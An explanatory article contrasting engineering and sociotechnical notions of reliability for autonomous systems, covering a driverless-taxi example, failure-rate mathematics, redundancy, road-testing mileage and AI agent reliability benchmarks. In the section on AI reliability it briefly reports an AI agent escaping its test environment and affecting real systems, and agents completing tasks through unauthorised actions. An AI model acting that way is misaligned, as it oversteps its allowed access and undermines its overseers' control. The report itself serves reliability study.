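# Engineering and sociotechnical notions of reliability for autonomous systems

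## Two meanings of "reliable"

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes and carries out decisions without continuous human supervision. Driverless cars are the most familiar kind, but others fly, carry supplies around hospitals, or run tasks on computer networks. Someone has to judge whether such a system is reliable before people let it work near them. Researchers use "reliable" in two senses. A system is reliable in the engineering sense if it behaves as its designers intended, and engineers usually express how reliable it is as a probability. Judging reliability in the sociotechnical sense also means considering the people, organisations and wider society around the system. The two senses often lead to the same judgement.

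An invented case shows how a system can be reliable in one sense but not the other. A driverless taxi detects a sheet of foil-backed insulation lying across the road and cannot classify it. The designers foresaw such cases and programmed the taxi to stop in its lane, switch on its hazard lights and call a remote operator. It does all of this correctly. But the street is narrow, with cars parked on both sides, and a fire engine on its way to a burning flat cannot get past until the operator moves the taxi four minutes later.

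The manufacturer's engineers can call the taxi reliable because its sensors, software and brakes all did what the design required. The fire crew can call it unreliable because they could not rely on it to let them through. Both groups agree about what happened, but the engineers judge the taxi's behaviour against its design, while the crew judge it against what people need from vehicles on the street.

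The engineers' yes has only weak support. In *Reliability*, a short NASA note, Adams counts a reliability statement as complete only when it gives a probability, an intended function, a period of time and a set of conditions. One stop on one night cannot establish a probability. It shows that the taxi conformed to its design that time, which is slight evidence of how often it would.

### The basic vocabulary

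The engineers' answer depends on the specification, the written statement of what a system must do and under which conditions. The taxi's specification includes the rule about unclassified objects. If it also required the taxi to give way to emergency vehicles, then the taxi violated it, and the engineers would agree with the fire crew. A fuller specification reduces the disagreement between the two accounts, and an engineer might reasonably reply that the whole dispute is due to a missing requirement.

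This reply has some merit, but designers can specify only the demands that somebody foresaw, and only in a form that a machine can follow. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, judged that nobody could yet turn written standards into formal specifications that software tools could check. They also found that most existing standards had little or nothing on autonomy and uncertainty, even though autonomy is both most needed and most dangerous in uncertain situations.

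A system fails when the service it delivers departs from correct service, so whether an event counts as a failure depends on how "correct" is defined. The taxi did not fail that night if correct service means stopping safely when in doubt, but if it means carrying passengers without obstructing the street, the taxi failed for four minutes, even though a log of component faults would be empty.

Fisher and colleagues call a system autonomous when it decides and acts for itself, without outside supervision or control. They grade autonomy on a seven-level scale that roughly follows the one SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes for road vehicles. At the lowest level, the operator does everything. Under "conditional" autonomy, the operator can look away but must step in on request. Under "high" autonomy, the operator can leave the system alone in certain circumstances, such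 as within a particular district. The invented taxi falls somewhere between these two levels, since it drives itself until it meets a problem and then calls for a person. Fisher and colleagues distinguish the level of autonomy from its scope, which is how much the system does by itself. A vacuum cleaner that steers around furniture has less scope than one that also schedules its cleaning to avoid disturbing the household.

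Their account of how tools developed helps explain why the word "reliable" is harder to apply to autonomous systems. The user of a simple tool such as a hammer knew how it worked and the rules for its use, and could break those rules in an emergency. More complex machines took over part of the operation, but their users could still follow or break the rules. With a self-driving car, people hand over the rule-following as well. In an ordinary car, engineers could take responsibility for the brakes and leave the driver to deal with the fire engine, by mounting the pavement if necessary. In a driverless taxi, that judgement falls to the designers, often years in advance, or to an operator who may be miles away.

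Safety means freedom from unacceptable harm, and a system can have either safety or reliability without the other. A taxi that will not start is unreliable but hurts nobody, while one that stops exactly as specified in front of a fire engine may contribute to a death. Fisher and colleagues define safety-critical actions as those whose failure could cause loss of life, significant property damage or damage to the environment. In the invented taxi case, however, the harm came from an action that succeeded.

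The sociotechnical account of reliability covers more than safety. The fire crew's complaint could be treated as a safety problem by calling the taxi reliable but unsafe, which would leave the word "reliability" to the engineers. That description works less well for a taxi that stops, as designed, for every drifting plastic bag. Such a taxi conforms to its specification and may never injure anyone, but passengers with a train to catch would soon learn not to depend on it, and so would the bus drivers behind it. The sociotechnical account covers their complaint too.

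Certification is a finding by an authorised body that a system, or the organisation behind it, meets set requirements. Fisher and colleagues stress that the assessment is legal rather than scientific, and that it usually involves an outside reviewer such as a regulator. The meaning of a certificate therefore depends on those requirements. An inspector who tested the taxi only against its rule for unclassified objects would pass it, which would not help the fire crew.

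### The source of the contrast

In *Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems*, Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues (2022) describe the "purely technical engineering-oriented" view of reliability as "coherence of the system behaviour with its design goals". They attribute this view to a textbook by Birolini and to O'Connor and Kleyner's *Practical Reliability Engineering* (2012). They instead understand the reliability of autonomous systems "in relation to society as their context of application", and so as a sociotechnical notion. They treat reliability as one facet of trustworthiness, alongside legality, security, safety and others.

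Yazdanpanah and colleagues wrote a position paper that argues for a programme of research and reports no experiment. Beyond the phrase about society, they do not define reliability in the sociotechnical sense, give a scale for measuring it or set a threshold that a system must reach. They also do not explain whose judgement counts when groups within a society disagree, as the taxi's passengers and the fire crew might. They focus on a proposed remedy, formal methods for reasoning about who is responsible for what.

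The paper is most specific about this notion when it discusses allocating tasks. It says that before anyone makes an autonomous vehicle responsible for transport, the vehicle must be capable of the task given the circumstances in its environment and the presence of other agents. This adds a requirement for the taxi. The fire engine is another agent, so a taxi that can complete its trips only when no fire engine needs the road has not shown that it is capable of the task. But the remark does not specify how many such encounters an assessor should test or how much delay to tolerate. The paper changes what people should compare a system with, but leaves the method of comparison for others to work out.

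The engineering meaning is also less purely technical than its label suggests. In the preface to the second edition of the textbook (1985), O'Connor complained of the "tyranny of the 'numbers game'" and stressed how uncertain any attempt to quantify or forecast reliability is. He kept the quantitative methods because he thought they help engineers who understand their limits, but he held that practical engineering and management were the only way to make highly reliable products. The 2012 edition, by O'Connor and Kleyner, has sections on controlling human variation in manufacture, training, organising a company for reliability, the customer's part in managing reliability, and safety and product liability. Reliability engineering dealt with people and organisations long before anyone applied the word "sociotechnical" to driverless cars. However, the 2012 sections mostly concern people involved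 in making or buying the product, and the fire crew was not involved in either.

Some researchers who care about the social setting still use "reliability" in the narrow sense. *Trustworthy Human-AI Partnerships*, by Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings, which Yazdanpanah and colleagues follow on trustworthiness, describes partnerships between people and AI as a new form of socio-technical system. Yet its list of what designers must consider separates the reliability of machines that take over human decisions from the ethical, legal and psycho-social implications. This narrow usage lets an engineer report a reliability figure without first settling an ethical argument, but readers may take the figure as an answer to the wider question of whether they can depend on the system.

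### Where "sociotechnical" comes from

The term began in British coal mining. In 1949 the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations, in London, was seeking working practices that might raise productivity in the newly nationalised industry, where output lagged behind mechanisation and absenteeism averaged 20 per cent. Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, revisited his old colliery in South Yorkshire and reported that small groups of men on a new seam were exchanging roles and shifts and managing themselves with very little supervision. Absenteeism was low, accidents were infrequent and productivity was high. Conventional parts of the pit used the mechanised "longwall" method, which gave each man a single task and left coordination to supervisors. Trist and Bamforth published a study of that method in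 1951. Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*, a podcast episode on the study, recounts that longwall working scattered the miners over long distances and across three shifts, so that no team saw the whole job, and the close bonds of the older hand-working teams gave way to blame and poor morale. Trist had already proposed, in a 1950 talk, that a work organisation is a socio-technical system of people and equipment, and that economic performance and job satisfaction depend on how well the two fit.

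The comparison between the two parts of the pit was not controlled. Better roof control had made it possible to work the new seam along a short face, so the technical conditions changed along with the organisation of the men, and may both have contributed to the low accident rate. This matters less for the sociotechnical concept than it would for a causal claim, because Trist argued that the technical and social sides can't be understood separately. Much of the difference between the two workplaces would not have shown up in an inspection of the machinery alone.

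Applying the idea to a driverless taxi stretches it. Trist distinguished three levels of study, which were the group doing a particular job, the whole organisation, and society at large. The remote operator belongs to the first and the taxi company to the second. The fire crew work for neither, so they appear only at the third level, where Yazdanpanah and colleagues also place their notion of reliability. Trist's field projects started with the working group, where researchers could watch who did what, and management and unions could agree to a change. Strangers who meet a taxi on a public street have no comparable arrangement with its makers.

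### One definition that contains both

Some researchers combine both accounts in a single definition. Fisher and colleagues start from the dictionary definition of "reliable" as suitable or fit to be relied on. For a system that offers a service, they take this to mean that the service is available when needed. They say the reliability of software depends on how consistently the system meets its requirements, "namely that it makes good decisions in all situations".

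The word "namely" joins two different tests. The first is whether a system meets its requirements, which can be judged by comparing its behaviour with a document, and the engineering account handles this well. The second is whether a decision is good, which depends on the situation and the people in it. The tests give the same result only if the requirements lead to a good decision in every situation the system will meet, and in the invented taxi example they do not. Fisher and colleagues, who are aware of this difficulty, write that a good decision often simply follows a rule, such as stopping at a red light, but that on rare occasions a system may need to override one, for instance by driving briefly on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash.

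The paper then treats the question of what makes a decision good as outside its scope, noting that psychologists and philosophers have studied it at length and that cultures differ over the answer. This is reasonable for a paper about verification technology and a framework for certification, but somebody else has to supply a standard for good decisions before the technology has anything to verify.

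One of their examples suggests how much that standard can vary. They distinguish a car that speeds because it has a mistaken belief about the limit from one that speeds because it has calculated that this is the best way to avoid an accident, and they argue that a certifier may need to know which happened. They add in a footnote that German law, when they wrote, did not allow drivers to exceed the limit even in life-threatening situations, on the reasoning that nobody should endanger one person to save another. Under that law, both cars break the rules. In a country that excused speeding in an emergency, the second car's software could speed just as often and still meet its requirements.

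## The engineering definition and its mathematics

The engineering account of reliability rests on a definition shared by ISO, IEC and IEEE standards and quoted in *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025). It defines a system or component as reliable if it can perform its specified functions under specified conditions for a specified time. This definition omits probability, which is essential in Adams's NASA note. To quantify reliability, engineers need function, conditions, time and probability, and each requires a decision.

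Suppose the driverless taxi has a small computer that receives braking commands from the driving software and works the brakes. Engineers call such a unit, with its own power supply and wiring, a channel. Its required function might be to apply full braking within a tenth of a second of a command. The engineer has to choose that threshold and decide whether a channel that brakes without a command has failed. Jenihhin, Sonza Reorda and colleagues (2019) point out in *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* that engineers can measure fault rates objectively but must judge subjectively whether a fault's consequence amounts to a failure.

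The stated conditions for the channel include its temperature range, supply voltage, vibration and maintenance. For the whole taxi, they also include the operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its makers intend it to drive. Jenihhin and colleagues describe dividing the world's variety into a countable number of such domains as a way to simplify the problem. A reliability figure applies only under its stated conditions, so a taxi's figure for dry roads does not show whether it is reliable or unreliable in snow.

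Time in a reliability figure needs a unit and a starting point. A thousand hours of driving takes 125 days for a taxi on the road eight hours a day, and 50 days for one that works 20 hours a day. Some parts age with miles or brake applications instead of hours. The probability also needs a population, because a single channel either completes its 1,000 hours or does not. A reliability of 0.9 usually means that about nine in ten similar channels would complete them.

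### From a failure rate to a probability

The reliability function R(t) is the probability that a channel works without failure from the start until time t. It begins at 1 and falls. The failure rate is the chance per hour that a channel fails in the next moment, given that it has survived so far.

The simplest case is a constant failure rate, which engineers write as λ. To find R(t), divide the period into n short slices. The channel survives each slice with probability 1 - λt/n, and it must survive all of them, so the probabilities multiply. As the slices get shorter, the product approaches

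R(t) = exp(-λt).

If λ is 0.0001 per hour and the period is 1,000 hours, then λt is 0.1 and R is about 0.905. Roughly 95 in every 1,000 channels would fail before the period ends.

The mean time to failure is the area under the curve of R(t). For a constant failure rate λ, lecture notes from Auburn University show that it equals 1/λ, which here is 10,000 hours. The probability that a channel lasts that long is exp(-1), or about 0.37, although people easily misread the mean as a lifespan. The median formula in a handbook from NIST, the US standards agency, gives about 6,900 hours as the time by which half the channels have failed.

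A constant rate is also a strong assumption. It implies that age makes no difference, so a channel that has already run for 9,000 hours is as likely to complete the next 1,000 as a new one is to complete its first 1,000. This is plausible for electronics in the middle of their life, when chance events cause most failures. Minitab's *Uses of the exponential distribution to model reliability data* warns against using the model for parts, such as ball bearings, that are expected to show fatigue, corrosion or wear within the product's expected life.

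The assumption of a constant failure rate has stayed in use partly because it is convenient. The National Academies trace how MIL-HDBK-217, a US military handbook for predicting failures in electronics, came to assume constant rates and to fit one generic rate to each type of component. Its 1965 edition used the same rate, 0.4 failures per million hours, for every single-chip integrated circuit. Engineers could add up such figures for all the parts of a device and get a precise total, but that precision came from the arithmetic.

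### Combining parts

Parts are in series when the system needs all of them to work. If failures are independent, the parts' reliabilities multiply, so a system with many reliable parts in series can still be unreliable. If the failure rates are also constant, they add. A braking system that needed two channels like the one above would have a reliability of 0.905 × 0.905, or about 0.819.

Parts are in parallel when the system needs only one of them to work. A parallel pair fails only if both channels fail, which has probability 0.095 × 0.095, or about 0.009, so its reliability is 0.991. MathPages' *Failure Rates, MTBFs, and All That* uses the same product to derive the distribution of the pair's time to failure. The pair's failure rate is no longer constant. It starts at zero, because a new pair can't fail until one channel has failed, and rises towards λ as more of the remaining pairs have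 only one working channel. The second channel cuts the risk of failure over the first 1,000 hours more than tenfold but raises the mean time to failure only from 10,000 to 15,000 hours, so comparing the two designs by mean life would badly underrate it.

Duplication protects only against the failure it was designed to prevent. If either of two computers can apply the brakes alone, either can also apply them by mistake, and adding the second computer roughly doubles the chance of that. The computers are in parallel for the function "brake when told" and in series for the function "do not brake otherwise".

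The figure of 0.991 also depends on the channels failing independently. A common-cause failure disables both at once, for example because they sit in the same overheated compartment or because one technician fitted both wrongly. Parts can fail together if they share a design, hardware, function, installation, maintenance or environment. Risk assessments of nuclear plants, which rely heavily on duplicate equipment, have found that common causes are the main reason redundant systems are unavailable.

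The beta-factor model, which the general safety standard IEC 61508 suggests, handles this by splitting each channel's failure rate in two. A fraction β of the rate belongs to causes that disable every channel, and the rest belongs to causes that affect one channel at a time. The pair survives if no shared cause strikes and at least one channel escapes its own failures:

R(t) = exp(-βλt) × [1 - (1 - exp(-(1-β)λt))²].

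With β at 0.1, the shared rate is 0.00001 per hour and each channel's separate rate is 0.00009. Over 1,000 hours the first factor is about 0.990 and the second about 0.993, so the pair's reliability is about 0.983.

| Arrangement, over 1,000 hours | Reliability | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.905 | 0.095 |
| Two channels, both needed | 0.819 | 0.181 |
| Two independent channels, one needed | 0.991 | 0.009 |
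| Two channels, one needed, 10% of failures shared | 0.983 | 0.017 |
| Three independent channels, one needed | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| Three channels, one needed, 10% of failures shared | 0.989 | 0.011 |

When two channels share a tenth of their failures, the probability that both fail nearly doubles. Adding more channels cannot reduce the failure probability below about 0.01, because the shared causes alone contribute that much. The effect is larger over short periods. In a single hour, sharing a tenth of failures makes the pair a thousand times more likely to fail, raising the probability from about one in 100 million for independent channels to about one in 100,000.

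So the result depends heavily on β, which is hard to estimate. Common-cause failures are rare, so estimating β takes records from many plants over many years. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has a database of these failures, which staff at Idaho National Laboratory compile from commercial plants' failure reports. Makers of driverless taxis have no comparable records for a newly designed computer. The beta-factor model also assumes that a shared cause disables every channel. In a system with three or more channels, a shared cause might disable only two, so analysts often use models with a separate parameter for each possible number of failed channels.

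### Software and the operational profile

The braking channel also runs a program, and programs do not wear out. A copy that has run for 1,000 hours is identical to a new one. If the program fails, the cause is a design fault that was present from the start and was triggered by a particular input. An ordinary program will fail again every time it receives the same input in the same state.

A program's behavior is repeatable, but its failures have a probability because the inputs that trigger them arrive by chance. Engineers therefore need the operational profile, the mix and frequency of situations that a system meets in use. A program's failure rate is the sum, over all situations, of each situation's frequency multiplied by the chance that the program fails in it.

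Suppose the program ignores a braking command that arrives while all four wheels are slipping. In a city with mild winters, the taxi meets that situation once in 10,000 hours on average. Its failure rate from this fault is then 0.0001 per hour, and its reliability over 1,000 hours is 0.905, as before. If the company moves the taxi to a colder city, where the situation comes up once in 1,000 hours on average, its reliability over the same period falls to 0.37, even though the program is unchanged.

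A second channel running the same program would not help, because both copies would ignore the same command. For this fault, β is 1 and the pair is only as reliable as one channel. The company could ask a different team to write the second program, but the two teams may well make mistakes in handling the same difficult situations.

The formula exp(-λt) can still apply to software. If triggering situations arrive at random and at a steady average rate, the probability of going a time t without one is exp(-λt), whatever the mechanism of failure. But λ then depends as much on the streets as on the program. Ice comes in cold spells rather than at a steady rate. It also affects a whole fleet on the same morning, so a company that treated its taxis' failures as independent would underestimate the chance of many failures on one day.

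Learned components make software reliability harder to estimate. A neural network gets its behaviour from training examples instead of written rules, so engineers often can't point to a faulty line or list the situations in which the network fails. Retraining may fix one failure and introduce others, so evidence about the earlier version is weaker evidence about the new one. The network also runs on chips that age. Jenihhin and colleagues found in 2019 that the reliability of the advanced chip technologies intended for autonomous systems was largely unknown, and that researchers only partly understood how hardware faults affect neural networks. Someone assessing a driverless car therefore needs failure rates for both the software and the hardware, but may not have good figures for either.

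### Keeping the definition for AI

The required function is also harder to state for newer kinds of AI. Lin and Zhang describe how it changes across several generations of system. Older machine-learning systems must give consistent and accurate predictions or classifications. Generative systems, which produce text, images or code, must give output that is trustworthy, safe and appropriate to its context. Agents, which pursue goals over many steps, must also reason, plan and deal safely with people and other agents. An engineer can time a braking delay with a stopwatch, but "appropriate to its context" already includes much of what the sociotechnical account covers, and somebody has to turn it into a test before anyone can calculate reliability.

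*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) keeps the classical definition but widens its terms. It accepts a reliability claim only if the claim comes with a failure definition, an operating envelope and evidence. The failure definition must cover unacceptable processes as well as wrong results, so an agent that completes its task through an unauthorised action has failed. The envelope names the intended users, the expected inputs, the software tools and the hostile conditions the system should withstand. The evidence combines tests before release with monitoring afterwards, and is no longer valid once the model, its tools or its instructions change materially.

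They sort failures into four levels:

- Technical component failures include wrong predictions, unsupported statements and faults in the software or infrastructure.
- Operational loop failures occur when an agent picks the wrong tool, trusts an outdated memory, skips a check or fails to stop, even though each output looks plausible.
- Agentic conduct failures are actions that violate limits on authorisation, honesty, privacy, safety or oversight.
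- Network and governance failures come from the way several agents pass on work and errors, or from weak supervision of the whole arrangement.

One incident can involve all four. In one example, an AI agent being tested for hacking skills finds a way out of its closed test environment, continues past the boundary and affects real systems, while poor oversight lets it happen. In another example, an assistant retrieves an outdated maintenance procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component seems to have failed. The system that the engineer assesses now includes a technician and a supervisor, which brings this version of the engineering account closer to the sociotechnical one.

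Pan and colleagues consider a system's behaviour reliable when it recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and stops or hands over to a person. The hypothetical taxi did much the same when it stopped in front of the insulation and called its operator. Under this rule, the stop could count as a success unless the definition of failure also included blocking a street.

They also apply the mathematics to driverless cars, using reports that four developers filed on public-road tests in California from December 2017 to November 2019. The event is a disengagement, in which the car leaves autonomous mode, and exposure is measured in miles instead of hours. The last column below shows exp(-λt) calculated from their rates.

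| Developer | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Estimated change in rate per month | Chance of 1,000 miles without one, at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | -2.1% | 0.92 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | -7.0% | 0.89 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | -13.6% | 0.80 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | 0.55 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because its cars drove much farther. The data can also be used to test the steady-rate assumption. If disengagements occurred independently, at a rate that changed only with the fitted trend, the monthly counts would have a predictable variance. The actual variance was about twice that for Waymo and about three times that for Pony AI. After allowing for the extra variance, Pan and colleagues could confirm improvement at Cruise and Pony AI but not at Waymo or Zoox. The figures in the last column are therefore less precise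 than they look. They are also not probabilities of avoiding a crash, since a car can disengage harmlessly or behave dangerously without disengaging.

The same paper warns against multiplying the reliabilities of AI agents in a system as if the agents were independent. It cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. Using one copy of a model to check another copy's work has much the same weakness as the taxi's two identical braking programs.

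### Measuring agents without a failure probability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, doubt that the classical definition can yet be applied to agents built on language models. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, so "failure" is ambiguous. It may encounter any web page, tool or request, so it has no fixed operational profile. Its operating conditions also shift as the software and data around it change. The researchers present their alternative as a working set of measurements and expect engineers to formalise the missing pieces later. They leave out deliberate attacks and broader sociotechnical questions, such as whether an agent's values match its users'.

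The twelve metrics cover four dimensions of reliability. Consistency means that the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness means that it copes with faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Predictability means that its stated confidence matches its results, and safety means that its violations of set limits are rare and mild.

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web browsing and work with files, and 26 from τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. They left out the other 24 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted every task five times. The team also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and introduced faults such as timeouts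 into a fifth of tool calls. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and another language model judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

On the leaderboard of Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent across 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Over 24 months of model releases, reliability improved a little on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Most agents handled technical faults well, but several did noticeably worse when someone merely rephrased the request. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each attempt but in a different order. Newer models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges or refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench.

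Reliability depends on consistency as well as average success rate. Two agents can each succeed 80 per cent of the time but differ in consistency. The first always solves the same four tasks out of five and always fails the other, while the second has an 80 per cent chance of solving any task on each attempt. If a user needs a randomly chosen task done correctly five times in a row, the chance of success is 80 per cent with the first agent and 33 per cent with the second. The first agent's operator can also find the task it always fails and give it to a person.

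The team scores outcome consistency as (2p - 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed, and then averages over tasks. An agent that grants the same refund request three times and refuses it twice scores 0.04 on that task, while one that fails all five times scores 1, the maximum. Under the textbook definition, by contrast, a taxi that never starts has a reliability of zero. On the leaderboard, the least accurate agent scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while one with 50.3 per cent accuracy has the lowest score, 0.55. The score is useful only alongside accuracy, and the team recommends reporting the two together.

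The formula for outcome consistency changed during the project. *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about the February 2026 preprint, reported a range of 30 to 75 per cent. Outside readers then noticed that the original calculation gave zero to every task without a unanimous result. On the corrected scale, and with newer models included, the range is 0.55 to 0.87. The team also blocked several ways for agents to find the GAIA answers, including through online copies.

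The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy needs care because the two scales are not comparable. The overall reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and an agent that gets five tasks in six wrong still scores 0.69. Predictability also depends partly on accuracy. It penalises the gap between confidence and outcome, so an agent that always reports complete confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. From the lowest-ranked agent to the highest, predictability rises from 0.43 to 0.84, but consistency rises only from 0.72 to 0.82 and robustness from 0.92 to 0.94. Much of the measured gain in reliability may therefore reflect better accuracy. These figures support the team's view that consistency has improved slowly, though robustness had little room to rise.

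Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that reliability might stop mattering if accuracy became high enough. They put the threshold for high-stakes autonomous work at between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent and doubt that language-model agents are on course to reach it. They note that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they don't expect progress to follow it, because they think going from 99 to 99.9 per cent will be about as hard as going from 90 to 99.

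How well the classical definition fits agents depends on the job. In τ-bench, an agent succeeds if the final database matches the correct one, and the tasks are fixed, so the probability of success per task is well defined. That probability would apply to a real airline only if customers' requests resembled those 26 tasks. An airline could check this by logging requests, failures and software versions, much as the California developers logged miles. Pan and colleagues argue that existing statistical methods would work on such records, but they found no repository of field data on agents that links each failure to the amount of use behind it.

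## How much operation proves a reliability claim

A log that links failures to the use behind them lets an engineer test a claimed failure rate. Suppose a taxi company claims that its driverless cars have at most λ fatal crashes per mile, and its fleet has driven n miles without one. If the true rate were λ and stayed constant, the probability of such a clean record would be exp(-λn), the same expression that gave the braking channel's reliability. When that probability is small, a fleet with a rate of λ or worse would have been unlikely to get so far, and this supports the claim. Engineers pick a small threshold α and solve exp(-λn) = α for the mileage:

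n = -ln(α)/λ.

At the usual α of 0.05, -ln(α) is about 3, so the fleet must drive about three times the average distance between events at the claimed rate. Engineers call this 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a fleet worse than the claim would drive that far without an event no more than 5 per cent of the time. It does not mean that the claim has a 95 per cent chance of being true.

### Hundreds of millions of miles

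*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's driverless car project, later Waymo, had 55 test cars at the time and had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009.

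Even a fleet with half the human death rate would usually fail this test, because it would have a 78 per cent chance of at least one death within 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the mileage needed for fleets that do have failures.

| What the fleet must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
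|---|---|---|---|
| Its rate is no higher than this, if it has no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its rate to within 20%, if this is the true rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Its rate is lower than this, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In the last row, a fleet that really is 20 per cent better has an 80 per cent chance of passing. With 5 billion miles, such a fleet would pass the test on deaths only half the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths or injuries before cars went on sale. Only the crash rate seemed possible to assess this way, and even that might take years.

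Driverless Future, a website, objects that RAND's figure of 275 million miles without a death should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, which would raise it by 6 per cent to 291 million. More seriously, *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND, Mobileye and Volvo all used the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The 275 million figure does not use that distribution, and at 5 billion miles a fleet 20 per cent better than human drivers would have about 43 deaths, enough for the approximation to work. But the approximation fails for much safer cars. For a fleet with an 80 per cent lower death rate, the RAND formula gives 78 million miles, which can't be right, because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million.

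### The limits set out in 1993

Aircraft designers face a much harder target. The rules for approving airliners allow about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, whereas human driving, at 25 miles per hour, results in roughly 270 deaths per billion hours. By the same formula, demonstrating the airliner rate would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying continuously.

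In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods could not establish failure rates as low as one in 100,000 years for software. They considered two ways to avoid the enormous testing time and rejected both. One was to use reliability growth models, which fit a curve to the lengthening gaps between failures as programmers remove faults. An engineer would have to extend the curve from failures days or months apart to failures 100,000 years apart, and only testing long enough to observe such rare failures could show that the curve still holds.

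The other was to have separate teams write several versions of a program. Suppose each of two versions fails in one hour out of 100,000. If they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Engineers could check each version's failure rate by testing it for 300,000 hours, which takes four months on a hundred machines. But the combined figure assumes independence, and Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment could establish independence at these levels. To rule out a shared fault that makes both versions fail once in a billion hours, engineers would have to run the pair for 3 billion hours, which is the test that writing separate versions was meant to avoid.

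Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year using a Bayesian method, in which an assessor starts with beliefs about the failure rate and updates them as evidence arrives. An assessor who starts by treating every rate as equally plausible, and then sees t hours without failure, should put the chance of another s hours without failure at t/(t+s). After a thousand hours without failure, for example, the assessor should put the chance of another thousand at only one half.

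Stronger initial beliefs would give better odds, but the conclusion would then depend mostly on those beliefs rather than on the test. A program that fails once in a million hours has a 99 per cent chance of completing a 10,000-hour test without failure, while one that fails once in a billion hours has a 99.999 per cent chance. A clean test hardly distinguishes them, so an assessor who ends up confident of the lower rate must have been nearly as confident beforehand. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* called the levels that could be claimed with scientific justification "relatively modest". None of these arguments implies that flight software is unreliable. A program may contain no dangerous fault, but its testers can't show this by running it.

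### Adding prior belief

The RAND formula treats a car's mileage as the only evidence about it. Developers know more than that because they run simulations, check designs and add simple backup systems that can bring a car to a safe stop. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, proposed a way to take this knowledge into account. One of them defended the idea in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, arguing that nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions that give some confidence before it goes into use.

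Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Few assessors could justify one, and when tests produce few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on details that they chose for convenience. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial description of the prior. In the main example, the assessor states an engineering goal ε, a confidence θ that the car already meets it, and a minimum failure rate that no car can beat, because tyres burst and engines fail. The method then searches all the distributions that fit these statements for the one that gives the claim the least support after the test.

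After a clean test, the least favourable distribution allows only two possibilities. With probability θ the car's rate is exactly ε. With probability 1-θ its rate is just above p, the bound that the company wants to claim. A car just above p is bad enough to make the claim false, but no other unsatisfactory car has a better chance of getting through the test. By Bayes' theorem, the confidence C that the true rate is below p after n clean miles is

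C = θ·exp(-εn) / [θ·exp(-εn) + (1-θ)·exp(-pn)],

and solving for the mileage gives

n = ln[C(1-θ) / ((1-C)θ)] / (p-ε).

Zhao and colleagues set p at the human death rate and ε at a hundredth of that rate. Their results for θ of 0.1 and 0.9 appear below, along with two more values from the formula.

| Confidence before road testing that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Clean miles needed for 95% confidence that it is at least as safe |
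|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Strong prior confidence cuts the RAND mileage by three-quarters, and weak confidence raises it by nearly as much. An assessor who is already 95 per cent confident needs no road miles, so the argument then depends entirely on how the assessor reached that confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting with records of similar systems that passed similar checks, and finding what share turned out to be free of safety faults after long use. Engineers have such records for some conventional protection systems, but driverless cars are too new to have many. The researchers place some hope in the backup systems, which are simple enough to verify by conventional methods.

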